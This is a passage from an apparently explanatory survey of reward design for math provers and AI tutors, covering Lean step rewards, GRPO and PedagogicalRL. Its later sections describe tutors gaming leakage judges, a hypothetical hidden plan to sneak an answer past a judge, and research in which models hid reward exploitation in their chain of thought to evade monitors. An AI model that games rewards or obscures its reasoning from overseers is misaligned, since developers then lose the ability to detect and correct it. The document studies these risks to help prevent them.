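The team also tried to reduce the computation used in the search. In an earlier experiment, each first-round proof got 3 preliminary judgments instead of up to 64, and only the best 32 proofs went on to revision. The researchers then looked at problems that the standard system had solved by revising an early attempt. In 14 of these cases (44%), the reduced procedure would have discarded that attempt. Human experts checked the final proofs in those 14 cases and found 13 correct, so the shortcut would have lost correct solutions.

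### Other results from the 2026 problems

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, each announced a perfect 42 that year, compared with Nemotron's 30. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its model's solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The graders marked the AI entries separately from the students' papers, and neither company has published enough detail to compare the number of attempts or the compute, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) points out. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) describes both scores as officially graded, though the press accounts rely heavily on the companies' statements.

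Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded his test, according to Jurnalul. The scores may be right, since Nemotron's panel also recognized complete proofs reliably at the IMO. But they lack the outside check that showed Nemotron's own estimate was too high. *Magenta* (2026) combines model and human grading for a system that writes both informal and formal proofs. OpenAI's Codex graded the system's IMO solutions, and a former IMO medallist marked them independently.

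The meaning of "official" has also varied. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported 35 points, but only Google DeepMind's score was officially certified. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* reports that company representatives at that year's closing party asked IMO graders to assess AI solutions on the spot. The grader who wrote it objected that such verdicts lack the safeguards of official marking, in which graders keep marks consistent by consulting confidential schemes, team leaders and each other.

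Another way to confirm a result is to have a program, rather than graders, check the proof itself. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* that they solved all six problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, and again with Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. Their system wrote the proofs in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks every step, and a solution counted only if Lean accepted it.

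## Formal proofs: step-by-step rewards from a proof checker

The judges described so far all read proofs in ordinary language and can overlook a false step. A proof checker such as Lean, which Zhang and colleagues used for their Olympiad solutions, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules, so a generator can't earn a reward just by sounding convincing. Lean also reports where a failed proof goes wrong, so researchers have tried to reward individual steps without using another model as a judge.

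### What Lean checks

A user of Lean first writes the theorem as a formal statement in Lean's own language. The proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof. The claim that n² + n is always even might look like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : Even (n^2 + n) := by
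  have h : n^2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The first line states the theorem for every natural number n. The second proves the factorization by algebra, the third substitutes it into the goal, and the last cites a library theorem about the product of two consecutive numbers.

The simplest reward uses only the final verdict. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, write it as

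R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise

where x is the formal statement and y is the proof. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that fills any gap and triggers only a warning, so the software that computes the reward has to treat a proof containing it as a failure.

Now suppose the generator writes this proof instead:

```lean
theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : Even (n^2 + n) := by
  have h : n^2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
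  have k : Even (n + 1) := by simp
  rw [h]
  exact k.mul_left n
```

The line that introduces k states that n + 1 is always even, which is false for n = 2. Lean reports an error there but continues as if k were true, and it reports no errors in the last two lines. Unlike the model judges that credited steps built on a false one, Lean rejects the whole proof, and its first error message points to the false statement.

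### Turning error messages into rewards

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) converts these messages into a step-level reward. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If Lean rejects it, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later tactics score −0.1. The last two lines of the flawed proof therefore score −0.1 even though Lean reports no errors in them.

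The method adds these scores to GRPO. Every token still carries the usual advantage, based on whether the whole proof passed. The first token of each tactic also receives

tactic's score − share of the group's proofs that Lean accepted

The first token usually names the tactic, such as `have` or `rw`, and this choice largely determines what the rest of the line can do. Suppose the flawed proof is one of four attempts and Lean accepts one of the others. Treating each line as a single tactic gives these advantages:

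| Line | Error reported | Score | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `have h` | No | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| `have k` | Yes | −0.10 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| `rw` | No | −0.10 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| `exact` | No | −0.10 | −0.93 | −0.58 |

The factorization in the first line is correct, but training still makes it less likely. Its first token gets a larger penalty than the −0.58 it would get from the whole-proof reward alone. The difference between a sound step and a false one is only 0.05. In the accepted proof, the first token of each tactic gets 2.48 and the other tokens get 1.73. The method gives extra weight to the choice of tactic in every proof, and only a little of that weight depends on where the error is.

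The location of the first error matters more when all four attempts fail. The whole-proof part is then zero, so the only remaining signal is −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from that error on.

A proof that takes Lean more than 15 seconds to check counts as a failure, but its tactics score 0, so the penalty is slightly milder than for a proof that Lean rejects. Kim and Yun saw no growth in average proof length, so the generator does not seem to have exploited this. A 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often needed longer. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, perhaps because they favoured concise proofs.

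### How much the step scores add

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, which wrote Lean code without any reasoning in ordinary language. Each model trained on 10,000 examples and made four attempts per problem. The experiments tested the models on MiniF2F, which has 244 problems mostly from competitions, and ProofNet, which has 186 from undergraduate textbooks. The table shows the percentage of problems for which Lean accepted at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

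| Model and test | Attempts | Before training | Whole-proof reward | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
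| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Training with step scores beat training with the whole-proof reward in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, where neither improved on the starting model. The gains are small. An advantage of 1.3 points on MiniF2F is about three problems, and most results vary by 0.3 to 1 point between evaluations. Kim and Yun do not report repeated training runs, which would show how much of the difference is luck.

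Much of the improvement on MiniF2F may come from the extra weight on each tactic's first token rather than from the location of the error. In one of their control experiments, STP-Lean received the same score of −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof, so the location no longer mattered. On MiniF2F, this version still beat the whole-proof reward by 2.0 points with 32 attempts and 0.8 with 64, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 for the full method. The location seems to have helped more on ProofNet, where equal scores lowered the results by about a point.

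Spreading the step score over all tokens of a tactic, or moving it to the last token, also lowered most results. Dropping the rule that everything after the first error counts as wrong lowered most results too.

Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. In one failed attempt at a 2019 IMO problem, the trained model had to prove that any function on the integers satisfying f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) is either 0 everywhere or has the form f(z) = 2z + c. It substituted nine pairs of small numbers and simplified the results, then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that cannot reason about an unknown function. Only the call to `omega` got the larger penalty. The substitutions got the smaller one because they were valid, although the approach had little chance of success. A score based on the chance of finishing the proof could have penalized them more,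 but estimating that chance takes many extra attempts.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, also tried to build finer rewards from Lean's feedback, without good results. They kept a pass/fail reward, with a small bonus for the right format, and let the model read Lean's error messages and revise its proof. With 32 attempts, one of their models solved 64.7% of MiniF2F with its first drafts and 68.4% after one revision. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting model had reached 65.5%, so the whole advantage came from the revision. Their stronger model gained less from revising, going from 75.4% to 76.6%. A second try would help somewhat even without an error message, but these results suggest that Lean's messages may be more useful as text for the model to read than as a source of finer rewards.

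### GRPO's bias towards likely proofs

A reliable checker also changes what training should aim for. A user can have the model write hundreds of proofs and keep any that Lean accepts, with no danger of picking a wrong one, so the model only needs to find a valid proof once in those attempts.

GRPO was poorly suited to this aim. He and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with the pass/fail reward, using 32 attempts on each of about 9,600 problems. On 200 other problems, the trained model did much better than the original with 1 to 16 attempts. Its advantage shrank with more attempts, and with several hundred it did worse than the original.

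To see why, suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a single attempt has a 1/2 chance of producing a valid proof, at least one of 512 attempts is practically certain to succeed, so raising that chance adds almost nothing. If the chance is 1/512, at least one attempt succeeds about 63% of the time, and raising the chance by a fifth increases this to 70%. Training therefore has to make rare valid proofs more likely if it is to help users who make many attempts.

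He and colleagues ranked the valid proofs for each training problem by their probability under the original model, then checked which had become more likely after training. GRPO had usually raised the probability of proofs near the top of the ranking, but almost never of the rarest ones. GRPO's formula doesn't require this, and they suspect it comes from how the optimizer updates the model.

Their remedy, the "unlikeliness reward", takes a little away from valid proofs that the model already finds likely:

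r_i = R(x, y_i) × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank_i) ÷ G)

G is the number of attempts, and the most likely attempt has rank 0. Suppose Lean accepts the most likely and the least likely of four attempts. Their rewards become 0.75 and 0.94, while the two invalid proofs stay at 0, as invalid proofs do however unlikely they are. The advantages of the valid proofs change from 1 each to 0.77 and 1.21, so the less likely proof gets more reinforcement. The method also skips groups in which every proof passes, because their rewards would differ only by rarity.

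Updating the model two or three times on each batch also helped. Likely proofs soon reach GRPO's limit on how much one batch can change their probability, so later updates act on the less likely ones. But each extra update added about 70 seconds to a training step that ordinarily took 190.

During one pass through the training problems, the original model solved 7,707 of them and ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. The version with the unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch solved 8,065. On the held-out problems, it also did better with many attempts, but slightly worse with one or two. This version used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but the stronger penalty alone brought no substantial improvement. After a larger training run, the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned version. With 128 attempts, it solved 50.6% of MiniF2F, compared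 with 51.2% for DeepSeek's, and 88.8% of the held-out problems, compared with 87.5%.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement matches the intended problem. A translation can therefore pass all of Lean's checks and still change the problem's meaning. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses this limit throughout its survey of formal mathematics.

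A sample problem in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* shows how easily this can happen. The task is to prove that 11⁵ − 5·11⁴ + 10·11³ − 10·11² + 5·11 − 1 equals 100,000. The formal version doesn't specify a number type, so Lean uses natural numbers, which have no negatives, and evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. This doesn't affect the result here because no intermediate value falls below zero. But if every 11 were a 2, the correct value would be 1, and Lean would instead compute 49 and accept a proof that the expression equals 49.

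A translation can also introduce contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Such errors matter for training because models usually translate the problems. Ji and colleagues used a translation model, and He and colleagues took most of their problems from a collection of about 140,000 machine-translated statements. Both teams chose statements that some model had already proved. That filter removes impossible problems but keeps those that a mistranslation has made easy. A generator that learned to look for contradictory assumptions would earn the full reward on problems that contain them.

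Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems before AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's formal prover, attempted them. Expert translation takes too much work for a large training set, so some teams use a model to judge whether a translation is faithful, sometimes with people checking samples. Jiang and colleagues point out that neither method certifies that the two versions mean the same thing. The process therefore again depends on a fallible judge, though this judge has a smaller task than a proof grader because it compares two short statements while Lean checks the long proof.

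### Whether a person can follow the proof

A pass/fail reward doesn't favour a clear proof over an obscure one. The system Seed-Prover wrote a proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO that runs to 4,357 lines of Lean, about 16 times as many characters as its proof in ordinary language. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to shorten such proofs. Its reward is

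R(x, y) = (length of x − length of y) ÷ length of x

where x is the original proof and y is the new one. The reward is 0 if Lean rejects y or if y is longer than x. Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 40 therefore earns 0.6.

The model trained with this reward shortened MiniF2F proofs by an average of 63.6% in one attempt, and proofs of harder Putnam problems by 14.9%. A second version learned by imitating its own successful simplifications. It did worse than the first with one attempt, but with 32 attempts it shortened the Putnam proofs by 26.3%, compared with 21.1% for the first version. Reinforcement learning had again improved the typical attempt but made the attempts less varied. Running the second version repeatedly on its own output shortened the MiniF2F proofs by 87.9% and the Putnam proofs by 57.2%.

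Shorter proofs can be clearer. One Putnam problem asks for a proof that 22/7 − π equals a certain integral. The original proof takes 1,097 tokens, while the shortened one takes 76 and consists mainly of the identity that makes the integral easy to calculate. But a single powerful tactic can replace an explanation, and some of the shortened proofs needed much more computation to check in Lean because they used brute force. The main results cover length, checking time and usefulness as training data, so they don't show that people understand the shorter proofs better. The method can use any measure a program can calculate, but no program measures human understanding directly.

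An earlier experiment at OpenAI did test legibility on people. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems in ordinary language and found that training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to check. As an alternative, they trained a small verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a "helpful" generator for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for incorrect solutions that it accepted. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

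As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful generator's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky one's. A generator trained only for correct answers also got more of them right than one trained for clarity as well. The verifier in this game needs known answers to learn from, while ProofOptimizer needs only Lean. The two approaches could be combined, with Lean guaranteeing that a proof is valid and a small verifier or human readers rewarding clarity, but neither experiment tried this.

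### Formal checking in late 2026

The best formal provers are much stronger than the small models in these reward experiments. Jiang and colleagues report that Seed-Prover has solved 243 of the 244 MiniF2F problems, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best systems. The results from Kim and Yun, and from He and colleagues, may not carry over to provers that reason at length before they write a proof.

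Companies now also use Lean to support claims of new mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The topics include the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

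When a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, mathematicians can focus on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the claim in the text. This is much less work than checking every step, though it can be hard when the definitions are new. Manuscripts without a complete Lean proof need a full review by experts or model judges. Jiang and colleagues add that a formal proof does not show whether a result is new or important, so manuscripts that Lean has checked still need expert readers.

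## PedagogicalRL: rewarding help that does not give the answer away

No program can check a tutoring dialogue the way Lean checks a proof, and developers cannot recruit real students for the roughly 16,000 dialogues in one training run. PedagogicalRL, a method by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, uses a simulated student instead. It scores each dialogue by testing whether this student can solve the problem afterwards and by having model judges decide whether the tutor guided the student or just gave the solution.

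### The practice dialogues

The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not change during training. They work on problems from the Big-Math collection that have a single numerical answer. The researchers kept only problems that the student solved on its own in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts, and used 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. Without help, the student gets 25% of its answers right on average. The untrained tutor gets 66% right, so it often has to teach problems that it cannot reliably solve.

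The student opens about half of the dialogues with an attempt at the problem, and the tutor opens the rest. A dialogue lasts at most 16 turns, though the tutor can end it sooner. The tutor is instructed never to reveal the answer. The student is instructed to cooperate, because a test will follow.

After the dialogue, the student writes eight complete solutions, and the whole dialogue receives one reward:

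r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

- r_sol is the share of the eight final answers that are correct.
- r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the dialogue, and otherwise 0.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty for a rejected dialogue, which the developer chooses.

An accepted dialogue therefore earns r_sol, and a rejected one earns r_sol − λ.

Training uses GRPO with eight dialogues per problem. All of the tutor's words in a dialogue get the same advantage, and the student's words are left out of the update. If a tutor asks five good questions and then gives away the answer, the penalty makes the good questions less likely too.

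### What the judges accept

A single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judges each dialogue twice with each of two sets of instructions. A dialogue passes only if all four verdicts are acceptances.

One set of instructions covers answer leakage, or telling the student the solution. The judge should reject a tutor that gives the full answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in one message or walks through the solution without involving the student. The tutor may confirm valid reasoning, correct mistakes and explain a point further if the student doesn't follow. In one sample dialogue that the judge should accept, a student asks how to integrate x·e^(2x), the tutor asks which technique suits a product of two functions, and the student suggests integration by parts. In one it should reject, a student asks for the limit of sin(5x)/x as x approaches 0, and the tutor replies that it is 5.

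The other set, which the researchers call "helpfulness", is mostly about style. The tutor's messages must be short, natural, complete and entirely in English, and the student should do most of the talking, so a tutor that answers a question about fractions with a long paragraph of worked examples fails.

Requiring four acceptances makes a missed leak less likely, but it also penalizes some good dialogues. If each verdict had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good dialogue, independently of the others, about 19% of good dialogues would be penalized.

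Neither set of instructions includes the correct answer or asks the judge to check the tutor's mathematics. This matters because a tutor can accept a wrong answer, as it does in a dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as a good example. In the problem, someone means to press the x² key on a calculator but presses the √x key and gets 9. The student has to find what the correct key would have given. The tutor explains that the original number must be 9² and asks the student to work that out. The student says 81, and the tutor congratulates the student on solving the problem. But 81 is only the number that the person entered. The x² key would have given 81², which is 6,561.

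In the researchers' bad example, a different model tutors the same problem and writes out the whole solution, but reaches 6,561. Under the formula, the student's final answers are the only safeguard against a polite, well-paced lesson that teaches the wrong thing. If the student repeats the wrong answer, 81, in all eight solutions and the judges accept the dialogue, the tutor earns 0.

### How large the penalty has to be

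Suppose the student gets 90% of its final answers right after dialogues that leak the answer, and 50% after dialogues that guide it. Some guided dialogues on hard problems barely help, and the student gets 10% right after those. The table gives the average reward for each kind of dialogue at four penalty sizes.

| Dialogue | Judges | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
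| Leaks the answer, 90% right | Reject | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
| Guides the student, 50% right | Accept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guides the student, 10% right | Accept | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With no penalty, leaking the answer earns the most reward. Leaking and successful guidance tie at λ = 0.4, and above that successful guidance earns more. But at λ = 0.75, leaking still earns more than guidance that fails. The student solves most of the training problems less than 10% of the time, so a tutor trained with a moderate penalty can still earn more by leaking when teaching is hardest. Once λ is above 1, no rejected dialogue can earn more than an accepted one, because r_sol never exceeds 1.

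The penalty has no effect under GRPO when every dialogue in a group receives it, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. Suppose the judges reject all four dialogues in a group, and the student's success rates after them are 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%. Subtracting λ from all four rewards leaves the advantages at 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever the value of λ. Training reinforces the dialogue with the highest advantage, which is probably the one that revealed the answer most fully.

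The researchers also tried a "hard" variant that avoids this. A rejected dialogue gets −λ in total, however well the student does afterwards. In the same group, all four rewards would be equal, so training would ignore them.

The penalty also cancels out when the judges accept every dialogue in a group, so only the student's success affects how the dialogues compare. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe a very large λ as making only pedagogy matter, but under GRPO that applies only to groups in which the judges accept some dialogues and reject others. As the tutor learns to satisfy the judges, they should accept every dialogue in more groups, and the student's success should matter more again.

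### What the penalty did

The researchers trained a separate tutor at each of several penalties and tested each one on the 500 held-out problems. The solve-rate gain is how much more often the student solves the problem after the dialogue than before it, in percentage points. They measured leakage with Gemma3-27B, a judge from another model family. It received the same leakage instructions as in training, so any gaps in those instructions would also affect the test.

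| Tutor | Solve-rate gain | Dialogues with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard variant, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Judges' verdicts only, no r_sol | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| Imitation of accepted dialogues | 8.9 | 36.0% |
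| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty for leaking the answer, training tripled the leakage rate, even though the tutor's instructions still forbade revealing it. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and reduced the solve-rate gain by only 5.3 points. The resulting tutor leaked slightly less than the untrained model, and its student improved almost three times as much as the untrained model's student. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered leakage to 5.4% but reduced the gain by another 9.7 points.

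The trend is uneven, since the tutor trained with λ = 1.0 leaked more and helped less than those trained with 0.75 and 1.25. Nothing in the formula would explain this. With 500 test problems, a gap as wide as 10.6% versus 18.4% is unlikely to come from the test alone, so the training runs probably vary a good deal. The researchers give one result per setting, although repeating the runs would have been fairly cheap, at about $400 each. They acknowledge that simulated dialogues can make training unstable. Their results support a moderate penalty over none, but cannot show whether 0.75 is better than 1.25.

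Removing r_sol had a clearer effect. The tutor trained on the judges' verdicts alone rarely gave away the answer, but the student gained less with it than with the untrained model. Training on the verdicts could teach the tutor to withhold answers, but the verdicts barely measure whether it helps the student make progress.

Imitating good dialogues was not enough either. A version trained on about 14,000 dialogues that the judges had accepted did worse than the untrained model on both measures. It also lost 9.4 points on MATH500, a test of the model's own problem solving, compared with 1.8 for the hard variant. One possible reason is that imitation trains a tutor only on successes, whereas GRPO also makes leaks less likely.

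LearnLM is Google's line of models for teaching. Both versions rarely gave away answers, but they hardly improved the simulated student's results. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may be too strict about withholding answers to help students who need more direct guidance. The comparison also favours their own tutor, which was trained with the same simulated student on the same kind of problem. LearnLM got the highest scores from MathTutorBench's separate model for rating teaching quality, so the low gains may reflect the simulated student as much as LearnLM.

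### Success by copying

The student can see the entire dialogue when it takes its final test. Its parameters never change, so without the dialogue it would do no better than before. If the tutor has stated the answer, the student only has to repeat it.

The results at λ = 0 look like this kind of copying. The student's score rises by 36.2 points, from about 25% to about 61%. That is close to the 66% the untrained tutor gets when it solves the problems itself, and about what a student would get by copying nearly every answer from the tutor.

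Copying whole answers cannot explain most of the improvement at higher penalties, unless the test judge missed many leaks. At λ = 1.5, the judge found leaks in 5.4% of dialogues. Even if each leak raised the chance of success from 0 to 100%, leaks would account for only 5.4 of the 21.2 points. At least 15.8 points must therefore come from dialogues in which the judge found no leak.

However, a tutor can also solve most of a problem without stating the final answer. In the calculator dialogue, the tutor works out that the original number is 9² and leaves the student only to multiply 9 by 9. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw tutors with low penalties do this more blatantly by reducing a problem to fragments such as "2+3=?". The student then gets the answer right, and the dialogue given to the judge is full of questions, but the student may still not understand why the problem calls for adding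 2 and 3.

A better test would be to give the student a different problem that needs the same method. If the tutor had helped with 3x + 5 = 20, the student might have to solve 4x + 3 = 19, where copying x = 5 would fail. A simulated student could take this test with the dialogue still in view, although it might then imitate the worked steps without understanding them. The researchers say the real measure is whether a student can apply the method later, and that they have not tested the tutor with real students. They also used only one simulated student and suggest adding others with different personalities and misconceptions.

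### Rewarding the tutor's plans

Some of these tutors could plan each turn in hidden text before replying. PedagogicalRL adds up to 0.5 to the reward for putting this text in correctly marked sections, whatever it contains. In the hard variant, planning raised the solve-rate gain from 12.6 to 20.5 points and leakage from 5.3% to 6.9%. In the ordinary version with λ = 1.5, it lowered the gain from 21.2 to 17.0 points and raised leakage from 5.4% to 7.4%.

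In *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026) also scored the tutor's hidden reasoning. In their example, a student claims that the solution of 4x + 6 = 2x + 14 is x = 2. The tutor notes in its hidden reasoning that the student is guessing and needs to slow down, then suggests that the student start by working out what they need to find.

A judge gives the hidden text a score, r_think, between 0 and 1, based on four equally weighted criteria:

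- whether the tutor considers the student's level and likely misconceptions
- whether it plans a sensible teaching strategy
- whether it connects the mathematical ideas
- whether it concentrates on the student's understanding, rather than only on solving the problem

The reward for the dialogue becomes

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × 0.75 + (r_think − 0.6) × 0.3

The hidden text can add at most 0.12 to the reward or subtract at most 0.18. Improving the text's score from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the reward by 0.12, about as much as one more correct answer out of the student's eight. The threshold of 0.6 has no effect under GRPO, because it lowers every reward in a group by the same amount.

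The experiment used the same student model and kind of problem as PedagogicalRL, but the tutor was an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before replying. Lee and colleagues trained one version with general tutoring instructions and another with instructions based on the mathematician George Polya's four steps for solving problems: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out and look back. They trained each version with and without the reward for hidden reasoning.

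| Instructions | Hidden reasoning rewarded | Solve-rate gain | Leakage | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No | 28.1 | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| General | Yes | 28.4 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Polya | No | 27.5 | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Polya | Yes | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |

With the general instructions, the extra reward made almost no difference to the student's results or to leakage. With Polya's steps, it added 1.9 points to the solve-rate gain and cut leakage by 4.2 points, but much of that cut reversed an increase that came with Polya's steps. Compared with the version that has neither Polya's steps nor the extra reward, the full method leaked 0.8 points less and its student's solve rate rose by 1.3 points more.

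Differences this small could be chance. If each of the 500 test problems contributed one verdict, even the 4.2-point drop in leakage would be only about 1.7 standard errors, and the researchers do not report repeated training runs. GPT-4o-mini judged leakage and helpfulness in both training and the final evaluation, so the tutors may have adapted to the way it scores.

Lee and colleagues report a much larger effect from letting the tutor reason at all, with the solve-rate gain rising from 12.0 to 28.1 points. But the tutor without hidden reasoning was a different model, the Qwen2.5-7B that PedagogicalRL starts from, and their results table lists no reward for it. Its gain of 12.0 points and leakage of 30.0% are close to the 11.3 points and 29.3% that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured for the untrained model. The comparison therefore probably mixes the effects of reasoning, a newer model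 and reinforcement learning.

Large general-purpose models did well without this training. With Polya's steps in its instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved a gain of 39.0 points, 11.0% leakage and an 82.0% helpfulness rate, better than the best trained tutor on all three. GPT-5.2 with the same instructions achieved a gain of 34.0 points with no detected leakage, but the judge rated only 44.0% of its responses helpful. With the general instructions, Gemini 3 Pro leaked the answer in 39.0% of cases, yet its student gained only 1.0 point. A student that can read a leaked answer should improve much more, so there may have been a problem with the dialogues or the scoring.

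The evidence that the reward changed how the tutor reasons is also weak. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label more than 150,000 sentences from the tutors. The clearest changes came with Polya's steps, whether or not the hidden reasoning was rewarded. The hidden text grew from about 155 to 185 words per turn, and the share of praise fell from around 8% to 6%. With Polya's steps in place, the reward reduced the share of unfocused exploration in the hidden text from 1.66% to 0.75%, a small change in something already rare. The researchers do not report the r_think scores, so it is unclear how much the tutors improved even by the judge's standard.

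### Should a judge read hidden reasoning?

The main objection to this kind of reward, which is not specific to tutoring, is that it could make a model's hidden reasoning less informative. Developers read this reasoning, often called the chain of thought, to find out why the model acts as it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs, but warns that changes in training could undermine it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarizes the argument against rewarding hidden reasoning directly, which is that the reasoning is informative because training has shaped it to be useful for reaching the answer, not to look a particular way.

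Suppose a tutor writes in hidden text, "The student is stuck, so I'll put the answer inside a question to get it past the judge," and then asks such a question. If nobody scores the hidden text, a developer who reads it can discover the trick. Under the reward that Lee and colleagues use, this plan might score 0.2, while a plan about building on the student's prior knowledge might score 0.9, even if it is followed by the same question. The second attempt earns 0.21 more reward, so training favours it. The student still gets the bad question, but the hidden text no longer shows the developer why the tutor asked it.

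Experiments in other settings have produced this pattern. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Baker and colleagues found that when they penalized bad reasoning, models kept exploiting the reward while writing reasoning that looked harmless. McCarthy and colleagues penalized particular strings of text, and the models learned to encode the same meaning. A reward for good plans applies similar pressure, because GRPO makes the low-scoring plans in each group less likely.

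OpenAI adopted a rule against this kind of grading in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 28 September 2026. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects to revise them. PedagogicalRL mostly fits this rule, since its judges score the visible dialogue and the hidden text earns a reward only for its format.

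However, hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work by Hadida and colleagues in which rewarding only outputs led models to obscure their reasoning, even on tasks outside the training. A tutor that learns to please judges in its visible turns could also start to write more presentable plans. Hidden reasoning is already an imperfect record without this pressure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, even though nobody was monitoring the model or pressing it to reason in a certain style.

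*Monitorability Is Trainable* investigates whether a reward can make hidden reasoning more informative after earlier training has made it less so. The reward is based on mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the hidden reasoning helps a reader predict the model's output. In tutoring, a plan to ask what 9² is would score well if the tutor then asks that, while a general remark about supporting the student would score badly because it could precede almost any reply. No judge rates the plan, so the tutor isn't rewarded for sounding like a thoughtful teacher. According to the paper, rewarding a model directly on a monitor's verdicts has brought limited improvements, some of which applied only to that monitor.

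Lee and colleagues do not discuss this objection or test whether their tutor's plans determine what it says. They could replace a plan with one from another dialogue and see whether the tutor's next turn changes. If the turn stayed the same, the reward would be improving text that neither the student nor the tutor uses. For now, the measured benefit of one or two points is small compared with the possible loss for anyone who relies on the plans to check the tutor's behaviour.

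## Simulated students as the source of a tutor's reward

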